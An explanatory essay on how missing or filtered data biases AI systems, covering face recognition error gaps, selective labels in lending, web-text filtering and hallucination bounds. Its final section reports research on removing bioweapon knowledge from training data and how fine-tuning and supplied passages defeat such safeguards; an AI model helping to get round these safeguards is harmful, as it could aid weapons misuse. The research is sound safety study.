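A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of unequal false positives. A network trained on few faces of some kind may not learn the details that distinguish them, so it may produce similar lists for different people.

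Face recognition has become much more accurate overall. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST presentation, shows that algorithms picked out Patrick Grother's 2004 portrait from among those of 12 million other people when given a full-profile photograph taken ten years later. But it also shows that one algorithm, using the same threshold for both groups, falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young Eastern European men and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of young West African men.

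NIST also tests searches, in which an algorithm compares one photograph with a whole database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of about 728,000 photographs taken at border crossings. It highlights one false-positive rate that was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another that was about 19 times as high for West African women. A different algorithm's rates were within three times its rate for Eastern European women.

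Part of such a gap can come from the database. It contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and a larger number of similar-looking people creates more chances of a false match. But that would explain only about a three- or fourfold gap, not a 200-fold one. The database contains fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so group size can't explain West African women's higher rate of false matches.

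The British test in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) removed this difficulty by balancing the database. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. It photographed 401 actors, extras and police cadets, then searched for them in a set of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. With no similarity threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed each person's own photograph from the database, so that any match would be false, and searched again at several thresholds.

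| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

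At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so combining the results for Black men and women would have hidden most of the problem. The test included 60 Black women, but a sampling error of a few percentage points can't explain a difference this large. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but there was a smaller gap in the searches that should have succeeded, where the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

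Setting the threshold therefore meant choosing between finding more suspects and falsely matching fewer people. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told about the bias earlier. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, police were using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says later versions greatly reduced the bias.

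The planned replacement did much better on the same people. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm found everyone and made no false matches in any group across a range of thresholds. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a very strict threshold, for example, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people and 92.5% of Black people.

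Both algorithms searched for the same volunteers, so neither people's faces nor the cameras made the older one's large gaps unavoidable. Better training data may explain the improvement, but the algorithms could also differ in design, and the laboratory didn't examine how the companies had trained them. The perfect result may not hold in use. The test photographs were generally good, and the Police National Database has about 100 times as many images as the test database, which gives an algorithm many more chances to find a lookalike.

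### Cameras, thresholds and who is searched

Poor photographs explain some of the disparity, mainly in false negatives. NIST's examples include underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, overexposed pictures of people with fair skin, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. Buolamwini and Gebru add that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. More training data can't restore detail that a camera didn't record. But exposure explains false-positive gaps less well, because NIST finds them even with good photographs. Very low resolution can also cause false positives. In one of Grother's examples, photographs of two different people received a high similarity score when one photograph was only 32 by 24 pixels.

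Some false matches come from the way police search. Investigators often ask for the most similar faces without setting a threshold for how similar they must be. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and better training data won't change that. A strict threshold can make false alerts rare. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that in 2024–25, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition were correct.

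The mix of people searched for also affects who is falsely matched. With the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory weighted the searches by arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can have a larger effect than the algorithm's own bias. But Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests, so their share of the false matches was still about nine times their share of arrests.

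### Wrongful arrests

CBS News counted more than a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Most of the people affected have been non-white, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, though a white grandmother from Tennessee also spent nearly six months in jail. We can't tell from these cases how much of the harm comes from training data. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found police were more likely to run face recognition searches on African Americans. That would lead to more wrongful arrests of African Americans even if the error rates were equal.

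In several cases, the outcome depended on how officers treated a match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the police department's own policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes the same mistake in Florida, where police treated a list of candidates as grounds for arrest.

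Human review is supposed to prevent this. Britain's Home Office says in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test that trained operators will check each candidate and an investigator will then consider the other evidence. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how many false matches the reviewers would catch. Lookalikes are also hard for reviewers to judge, because the software selects faces that resemble the suspect's.

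### Consent

Closing a gap with new data means collecting it from the people earlier datasets left out. In March 2019, NBC News reported that IBM had taken nearly a million photographs from Flickr, without asking the people in them, for a dataset intended to make face recognition fairer. That October, the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards. Some contractors said their supervisors had told them to hide the fact that they were recording faces.

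Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting a group for data collection can bypass consent or place an unfair burden of surveillance on that group. Testing raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of politicians, published under permissive licences, but there are far too few such portraits to train a face recognition system. The National Physical Laboratory's 401 volunteers gave informed consent, but the photographs it searched came from the custody records of about 116,000 people.

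Members of an under-represented group may also have reason to refuse to be included in the data. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that police can often search for members of a group even when face datasets contain few of its faces. More accurate recognition would protect these people from some false matches, but it would also help police track them.

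## Outcomes that were never recorded

A bank usually keeps the applications it turns down, so its data can include many refused applicants, but not their outcomes, because nobody repays or defaults on a loan they never received. This is an example of selective labels. Bail has the same problem. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, detaining a defendant before trial hides the outcome that a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing.

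### A lending example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a lender.

| Applicants | Number | Would default | Default rate | Outcome recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 30 | 5% | Yes |
| Refused | 400 | 120 | 30% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | Only for the approved |

The recorded default rate is 5%, but the true rate among all applicants is 15%. A model trained on the 600 approved loans will tend to underestimate the risk of the kinds of people the lender used to refuse. If the model wrongly approves someone, the lender eventually sees the default and can learn from it, but the lender never finds out about a wrongful refusal. In this example, 280 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. The next model then trains on the loans that this one approved.

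Without further assumptions, the records give very little information about the true rate. It could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 400 would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would have. The range can be wider in real data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lender, covering 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 refused applications. The default rate among all these applicants could be anything from 2% to 89%.

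### What each correction assumes

Lenders use the term reject inference for methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Suppose the lender in the example also recorded whether each applicant had a steady income.

| Income | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 500 | 15 (3%) | 100 |
| Irregular | 100 | 15 (15%) | 300 |

The simplest assumption is that refused applicants default as often as approved ones with the same recorded features. That gives 3 defaults among the refused applicants with steady incomes and 45 among the others, for an overall rate of 7.8%. This is closer to the true rate than 5%, but still only about half of it. The assumption would hold if the lender had decided on income alone. It fails here because loan officers also refused people for good reasons they didn't record.

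Importance weighting relies on the same assumption, and it can't correct for the absence of kinds of applicants the lender never approved. Bücker reports in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) that 66% of refused applications in LendingClub's 2014 data had a credit score below 662, the lowest score of any funded loan.

Another method, parceling, assumes that refused applicants are riskier than similar approved ones by a factor that an analyst chooses. In the example, a factor of 2.5 gives the right answer, 15%, while a factor of 4 gives 22.2%. The records fit either factor equally well, so the method's accuracy depends on the analyst's guess.

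Heckman's selection model, from 1979, tries to estimate the effect of the unrecorded reasons. It uses two equations. An applicant gets a loan if γz + u is above zero, and the outcome is βx + v, where z and x are recorded features and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. If u and v have a correlation of ρ, then among approved applicants

average outcome = βx + ρσ × λ(γz), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

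Here σ is the spread of v, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of c, which equals the chance of approval. The analyst first estimates γ from all applicants, since the lender knows whom it approved. The analyst then calculates λ for each approved applicant and adds it to the outcome model as an extra feature. For someone with a 95% chance of approval, λ is about 0.1, and for someone with a 10% chance it is about 1.8. A person approved despite such a low chance probably had something unrecorded in their favour, and adding λ lets the model account for that.

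The formula assumes that u and v follow bell curves. To work reliably, the model also needs a factor that affected approval but not repayment. Otherwise λ depends on the same features as the outcome, and the data can hardly separate its effect from theirs. The choice of loan officer could be such a factor if applications reach officers more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) bases a correction on this idea, since an applicant whom one officer refused might have got a loan from another. A lender that applies one automated rule to everyone has no such variation.

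Some other corrections need the reverse, a feature that predicts default but played no part in approval. Bücker proves that no such feature exists if the lender approves people by a score built to predict default as well as possible, because such a score already uses every feature that would improve it. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, used data from a German bank that approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. For the required feature, it used months at the current address, which had little effect on approval but hardly predicted default either. The analysis estimated that good risks had about 939 times the odds of approval of otherwise similar bad risks. When Bücker rechecked it, values from about 1.6 to 630,000 also fit the data.

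Random approval avoids these assumptions. If the lender in the example approved 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random, it would expect about 12 defaults, or 30%. Applying that rate to all 400 gives an estimated overall default rate of 15%, typically off by about three percentage points because the sample is small. The cost is the losses on those 12 defaults, minus whatever the lender earns from the other 28 loans.

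### Testing the corrections on random loans

Few studies have had random approvals to check against. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) had them from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the usual way, and on 66% of the 1,967 approved at random. The random approvals produced about 1,300 such loans, some 530 more than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

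The researchers trained models after applying different corrections and tested them on the random loans. They measured the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates of 20–40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those ranked safest |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model with a yes-or-no outcome | 30.2% |
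| Two-step Heckman model | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 22.1% |

Their method discards the refused applicants who are most and least like the approved ones, and guesses labels only where a simple model is confident. It lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points, and most standard corrections made almost no difference. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that the Heckman models did badly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which left little room for unrecorded reasons to affect the decisions. In their simulations, the Heckman model performed better than the alternatives once a hidden feature had overridden more than a fifth of the decisions.

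Correcting the test helped more than correcting the training data. The researchers estimated how often a model would rank a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one. Estimates based only on approved loans were off by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers filled in the refused applicants' outcomes at random, using the probabilities from an existing score, the error fell to about one point. For this lender, at least, a rough guess about refused applicants was much better than leaving them out.

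### When a model chooses its next training data

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had a feedback loop in its recommendations. Its first ranking model learned from clicks recorded before any such model ranked the results. Once that model was in use, the new data covered mostly images it had ranked highly. Engineers then trained a model with the same features on the latest data, and it couldn't beat the old one. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), they removed the loop by showing unranked random images for a small percentage of requests. This is the same remedy as approving loans at random, but showing a dull image does much less harm than making a bad loan.

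In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated a lender that started with a random sample of customers from a real loan dataset. In each later round, new people applied, the current model decided whom to accept, and the lender retrained the model on its old and new customers. The researchers also trained a comparison model on everyone who applied. Across three datasets and two types of model, the lender's accuracy slipped in nearly every setting, while the comparison model's stayed about level. But the lender's recall, the share of good borrowers its model accepts, appeared to rise.

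That rise occurs because the data leave out people who were refused but would have repaid. In the lending example, the lender approved 570 of the 850 people who would have repaid, so its true recall is 67%. Its loan records include only the 570 it approved, so recall measured from those records is 100%. In the simulation, the initial random sample included some good borrowers whom the model would have refused, but later rounds added none, so their share of the data kept shrinking.

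The loop doesn't always make a model worse. In a similar simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the lender's model improved over the rounds as its data grew. It still accepted more bad loans than a model trained on all applicants, by about six percentage points on average. The results probably differ because Scarone and Baeza-Yates began with enough data that adding more would barely have helped, so the main effect was the harm from the skewed selection. In both simulations, the lender could have had a better model but couldn't tell this from its own records.

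Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, could create a similar loop. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, and police record half of them where they patrol heavily and a quarter elsewhere. If last year's count happened to be slightly higher in one district, the software sends the patrols there. Police then record 50 offences in that district and 25 in the other, so the patrols stay. This example assumes that officers discover the offences themselves, as they often do with drug possession. Victims report many burglaries regardless of where police patrol, so the loop would be much weaker in a system trained only on those reports. That system would still miss crimes in places where people are reluctant to call the police.

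### When the decision changes the outcome

A decision can also alter the outcome that gets recorded. A common rule in US credit scoring counts several lender inquiries within 14 days as one, so two borrowers with nearly identical histories can get different scores if one inquiry falls just outside the window. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) used this natural experiment in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* and found that an extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This did not increase defaults among borrowers with clean records, but among those who already had negative marks, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Duarte and Fonseca attribute at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group to the scores themselves. A model trained on these records would count defaults that a low score helped cause as evidence that the score was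 right.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but one team also tested a system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

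The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds another likely reason, that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

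Accuracy tests could not have caught this. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed had 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing, all from the same records. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, and most had survived. A model that rated them as low risk would have scored well, and correcting it would probably have lowered its score. Doctors needed to know how these patients would do without hospital care, which neither set could show.

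The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing that feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could find the asthma weight and change it.

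Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that calculates risk by adding up a separate curve for each feature and terms for a few pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate on the pneumonia data than two less readable methods. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they couldn't confirm this from the model. Random assignment would settle the question, as it does for loans, but it would mean sending some high-risk patients home, and the researchers note that randomising care is usually unethical.

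## Text that is filtered out, never collected or seen only once

People who train a language model on a published collection of web text usually can't see what its makers left out, which can be most of the text they started with. C4, the collection on which Google trained its T5 model, contains 156 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 11% of the 1.4 trillion tokens of web text that software identified as English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 without its main filters so that others could study what the filters had removed.

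### From the web to a training set

Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Conversations, private messages and printed text are missing unless someone has put them online. Website owners can also post a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, though obeying it is voluntary. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined the rules of the websites behind C4 in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) and found that new restrictions within a single year had put about 5% of C4's text off limits, but at least 28% of its most actively maintained and important sources. A crawler that obeys the new rules therefore loses a larger share of these sources than of the web in general. C4 still contains their old pages because its makers used a crawl from April 2019.

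A small classifier then estimates how likely each page is to be in the wanted language, and people choose the score a page needs to be kept. For English, the C4 dataset's threshold was 99%. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the threshold for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection from 2024, was only 65%. Pages in a dialect tend to score lower, so a strict threshold removes more of them.

Another program removes near-identical copies of pages, partly so that the model doesn't memorise them. This also erases the record of how often each text appeared. Fixed rules then remove text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. C4's makers dropped every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and every page with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove menus and buttons, but they would also remove much poetry. FineWeb's makers adopted C4's rules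 except the one about punctuation.

Next, a quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the makers keep those above a threshold. Someone has to supply the examples of good text that train it. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, with random web pages for contrast. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the makers of DCLM, another open collection, used AI-generated instructions and answers, along with top-voted answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, a language model rated the educational value of sample pages, and a smaller classifier learned to imitate its ratings. The makers set the passing score at 3 out of 5, which kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, whereas a passing score of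 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

Finally, developers decide how much of each collection to use. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained one test model on FineWeb-Edu and another on DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on exam-style questions and the DCLM model on common-sense ones, so after trying several ratios, *SmolLM2* used 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. Software can also search for filters and mixtures automatically. Either way, the result depends on the tests, and text that improves none of the scores is likely to get a small share.

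### What a list of banned words removed

C4's makers also deleted every page that contained at least one word from a list of offensive terms. The list was written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. This filter removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters, but 21% of their text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

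Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identities the researchers checked, sexual orientations were most strongly linked to deletion. They read a sample of 50 deleted pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

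The list also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English.

These dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the classifier, which was built from tweets and census data, often mislabels web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read pages that the classifier had assigned to their dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the deleted pages were not examples of the dialect. But according to a separate tool that detects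 grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", filtering with the word list made every feature measured rarer.

The list accounts for only a small part of the dialect's scarcity. According to Deas and colleagues' counts, restoring everything it deleted would raise the share of pages labelled as African American English from just under 0.08% to 0.11%. The rest must come from other filters and from what people put on the web.

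Filters also miss text they are meant to remove. In the filtered version of C4, Deas and colleagues found many offensive words that writers had misspelled or partly replaced with asterisks. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four newer filters on individual sentences. All four kept an advertisement for cannabis sweets, but one removed practical health advice that the other three kept.

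### Whose writing gets a high quality score

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small, but together they add up. Doubling local home values went with an increase of one percentage point. They estimated that a school in a wholly urban area, with home values four times as high and a share of graduates 50 percentage points higher, would score about 12 points higher than an otherwise similar school in a wholly rural area. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

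Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The scores also agreed poorly with other judgments of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Among essays from an English test, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction. The study measured which text would pass the filter, not how a model trained on that text would behave.

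More recent classifiers have similar problems. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. The dialect's share is lowest in the most strictly filtered collection:

| Collection | Pages labelled as African American English |
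|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Selecting for educational value therefore cut the share in FineWeb by a factor of about 30. Some of this reduction is intentional, since song lyrics and casual posts rarely teach much. But the classifier also responds to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, rewrote documents in the format of Wikipedia articles, which changed the classifier's decision from reject to accept for about 7% of them.

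A quality classifier can learn a shortcut, just as the pet classifiers learned fur colour. In one case from *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the examples of good text tended to be shorter than the random web pages, and the classifier learned to score shorter texts higher. The bias disappeared only when the researchers compared the good examples with web pages of similar length. They also found that such filters help mainly by removing text that resembles the bad examples, so the remaining text doesn't necessarily resemble the good ones.

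Filtering usually raises test scores, which is why developers use it, but it also removes some useful text. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) divided websites by how central they are in the network of links. Models trained on central sites, such as Facebook and Wikipedia, did better at symbolic reasoning, while models trained on sites at the edges did better on science and factual knowledge. An equal mix averaged 41.4% on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% for random pages, and combining links with quality scores raised the average to 43.8%.

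In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected pages for both quality and variety. On FineWeb, this scored 1.4 points higher than random selection and 1.9 points higher than selecting for quality alone, so selecting only for quality did slightly worse than choosing at random. On DCLM, which had already been heavily filtered, selecting for quality did beat random selection. The differences were small, and so were the models, but the results suggest that a strict filter can remove enough variety to cancel its benefits.

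### Languages and regions with less text

Even within English, the web overrepresents some countries. Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51% of the pages in C4. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. A server's location is a poor guide to where the author lives, because many websites use data centres abroad, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

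Strict filtering leads to more repetition of training data in languages with less text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers trained small models on 103 billion tokens each. When they kept only the best-scoring 10% of Arabic text, they had to repeat it ten times to reach that total. In the other languages, they never had to use a token more than twice.

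A language can have plenty of text but little on some subjects. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that Romanian web text contains much less about science, mathematics and technology than English web text, and more about finance and food. Filtering can't add text on the scarce subjects, but it did improve the Romanian model's test scores.

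The tests have similar gaps. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) counted web text about cultural topics by region and found some for every combination of topic and region, but the amounts differed by a factor of more than 100. No test covered 21% of the combinations, so developers can't measure how well their models handle them. A gap in the data can even raise scores on existing tests. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers kept only the English captions in a collection of web images. The resulting model understood other cultures less well and did worse for poorer groups, but its scores on Western-centred tests rose.

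### Facts seen only once

Many facts appear on one web page or none. It is possible to estimate how much is missing from a collection by counting what appears in it exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next item is new ≈ (number of items seen once) / (sample size)

Suppose someone collects 50 statements of people's birthdays. Three celebrities appear ten times each, six people appear twice each and eight people appear once each. The estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 8/50, or 16%. This estimate comes from treating one of the 50 statements, picked at random, as if it were the next one. Its subject is missing from the other 49 only if that person appears once, which is true of 8 of the 50 statements.

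In *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (2018), Chung, Haas and colleagues applied this estimate to training data from several overlapping sources. They had to count the items before removing duplicates, because afterwards every item appears once and the formula would give a 100% chance that the next one is new. The estimate applies only to further items from the same sources. If none of those sources mentions people from some region, the counts don't reveal the omission.

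*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to show that some factual errors are unavoidable in a base model, one that has finished its main training on text but has not been trained further in how to answer people. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. If the training data never mentions someone's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So the error rate on birthdays should be at least roughly the chance that a question concerns someone whose birthday is missing from the data. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data are about people whose birthday is stated only once, this chance is about 20%. The model may well have memorised those birthdays, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

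The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20% and N at 100 million, the second and third terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90 points and the formula gives no useful lower limit on the error rate.

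The result would be false without δ, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would have a δ close to 1. But a base model is trained to imitate its training text, where a question about a birthday usually comes with a date. To match that text, it has to give dates about as often, including for people it has no information about.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the limit, also shows that no much higher limit can hold in general, because a program that memorises every fact it has seen and fills in the rest at random can be well calibrated with an error rate close to the missing share. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier limit becomes meaningless when the collection is large compared with the number of plausible statements it lacks, unless one also assumes something about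 how common different facts are.

Some of a model's mistakes have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, counted correctly. The two models probably had similar training data, so the difference seems to come from how they worked out the answer.

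### Guessing or abstaining

Developers train a base model further before they release it, and this training can teach it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage that answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for it. If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing never lowers a model's score and will sometimes raise it.

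"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence level t in the question, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p > t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance loses a point on average and should abstain.

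Ordinary scoring can also hide how often a model guesses. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, while the second gives two wrong answers and declines 38 times. A test that counts only right answers gives both models the same score.

Developers can influence this behaviour without adding the missing facts. Kalai and colleagues cite several training methods that reduce false statements, including one that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. A model that abstains still lacks the fact, but the user knows to look elsewhere.

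### Removing knowledge on purpose

Some developers create gaps deliberately to keep a model from learning something dangerous. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Removing every flagged document eliminated 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

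Like C4's word list, this one caught a lot of harmless text. It flagged 9.4% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training, and a classifier that checked the flagged documents confirmed only about half of them. Even so, the models trained without any of the flagged documents did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, but they did no better than chance on one test of potentially dangerous biology.

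The gap was also hard to fill. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the knowledge in models with one of the other safeguards, but not in the filtered models.

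O'Brien and colleagues don't consider filtering enough protection by itself. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could do the same. Combining fine-tuning with such passages defeated every defence they tried. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can also run 10,000, so the main obstacle is finding suitable text. The biology dataset they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. The tests were multiple-choice questions about related facts, so the results are weak evidence of whether anyone could make a weapon. The models were also much weaker than the leading ones.

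Removing toxic text has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues describe two 2025 studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data and later trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Some of these models were easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on the unfiltered text. The researchers suggested that a model may need to see harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text, but not to precise technical facts that appear in only a few documents. That would explain both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

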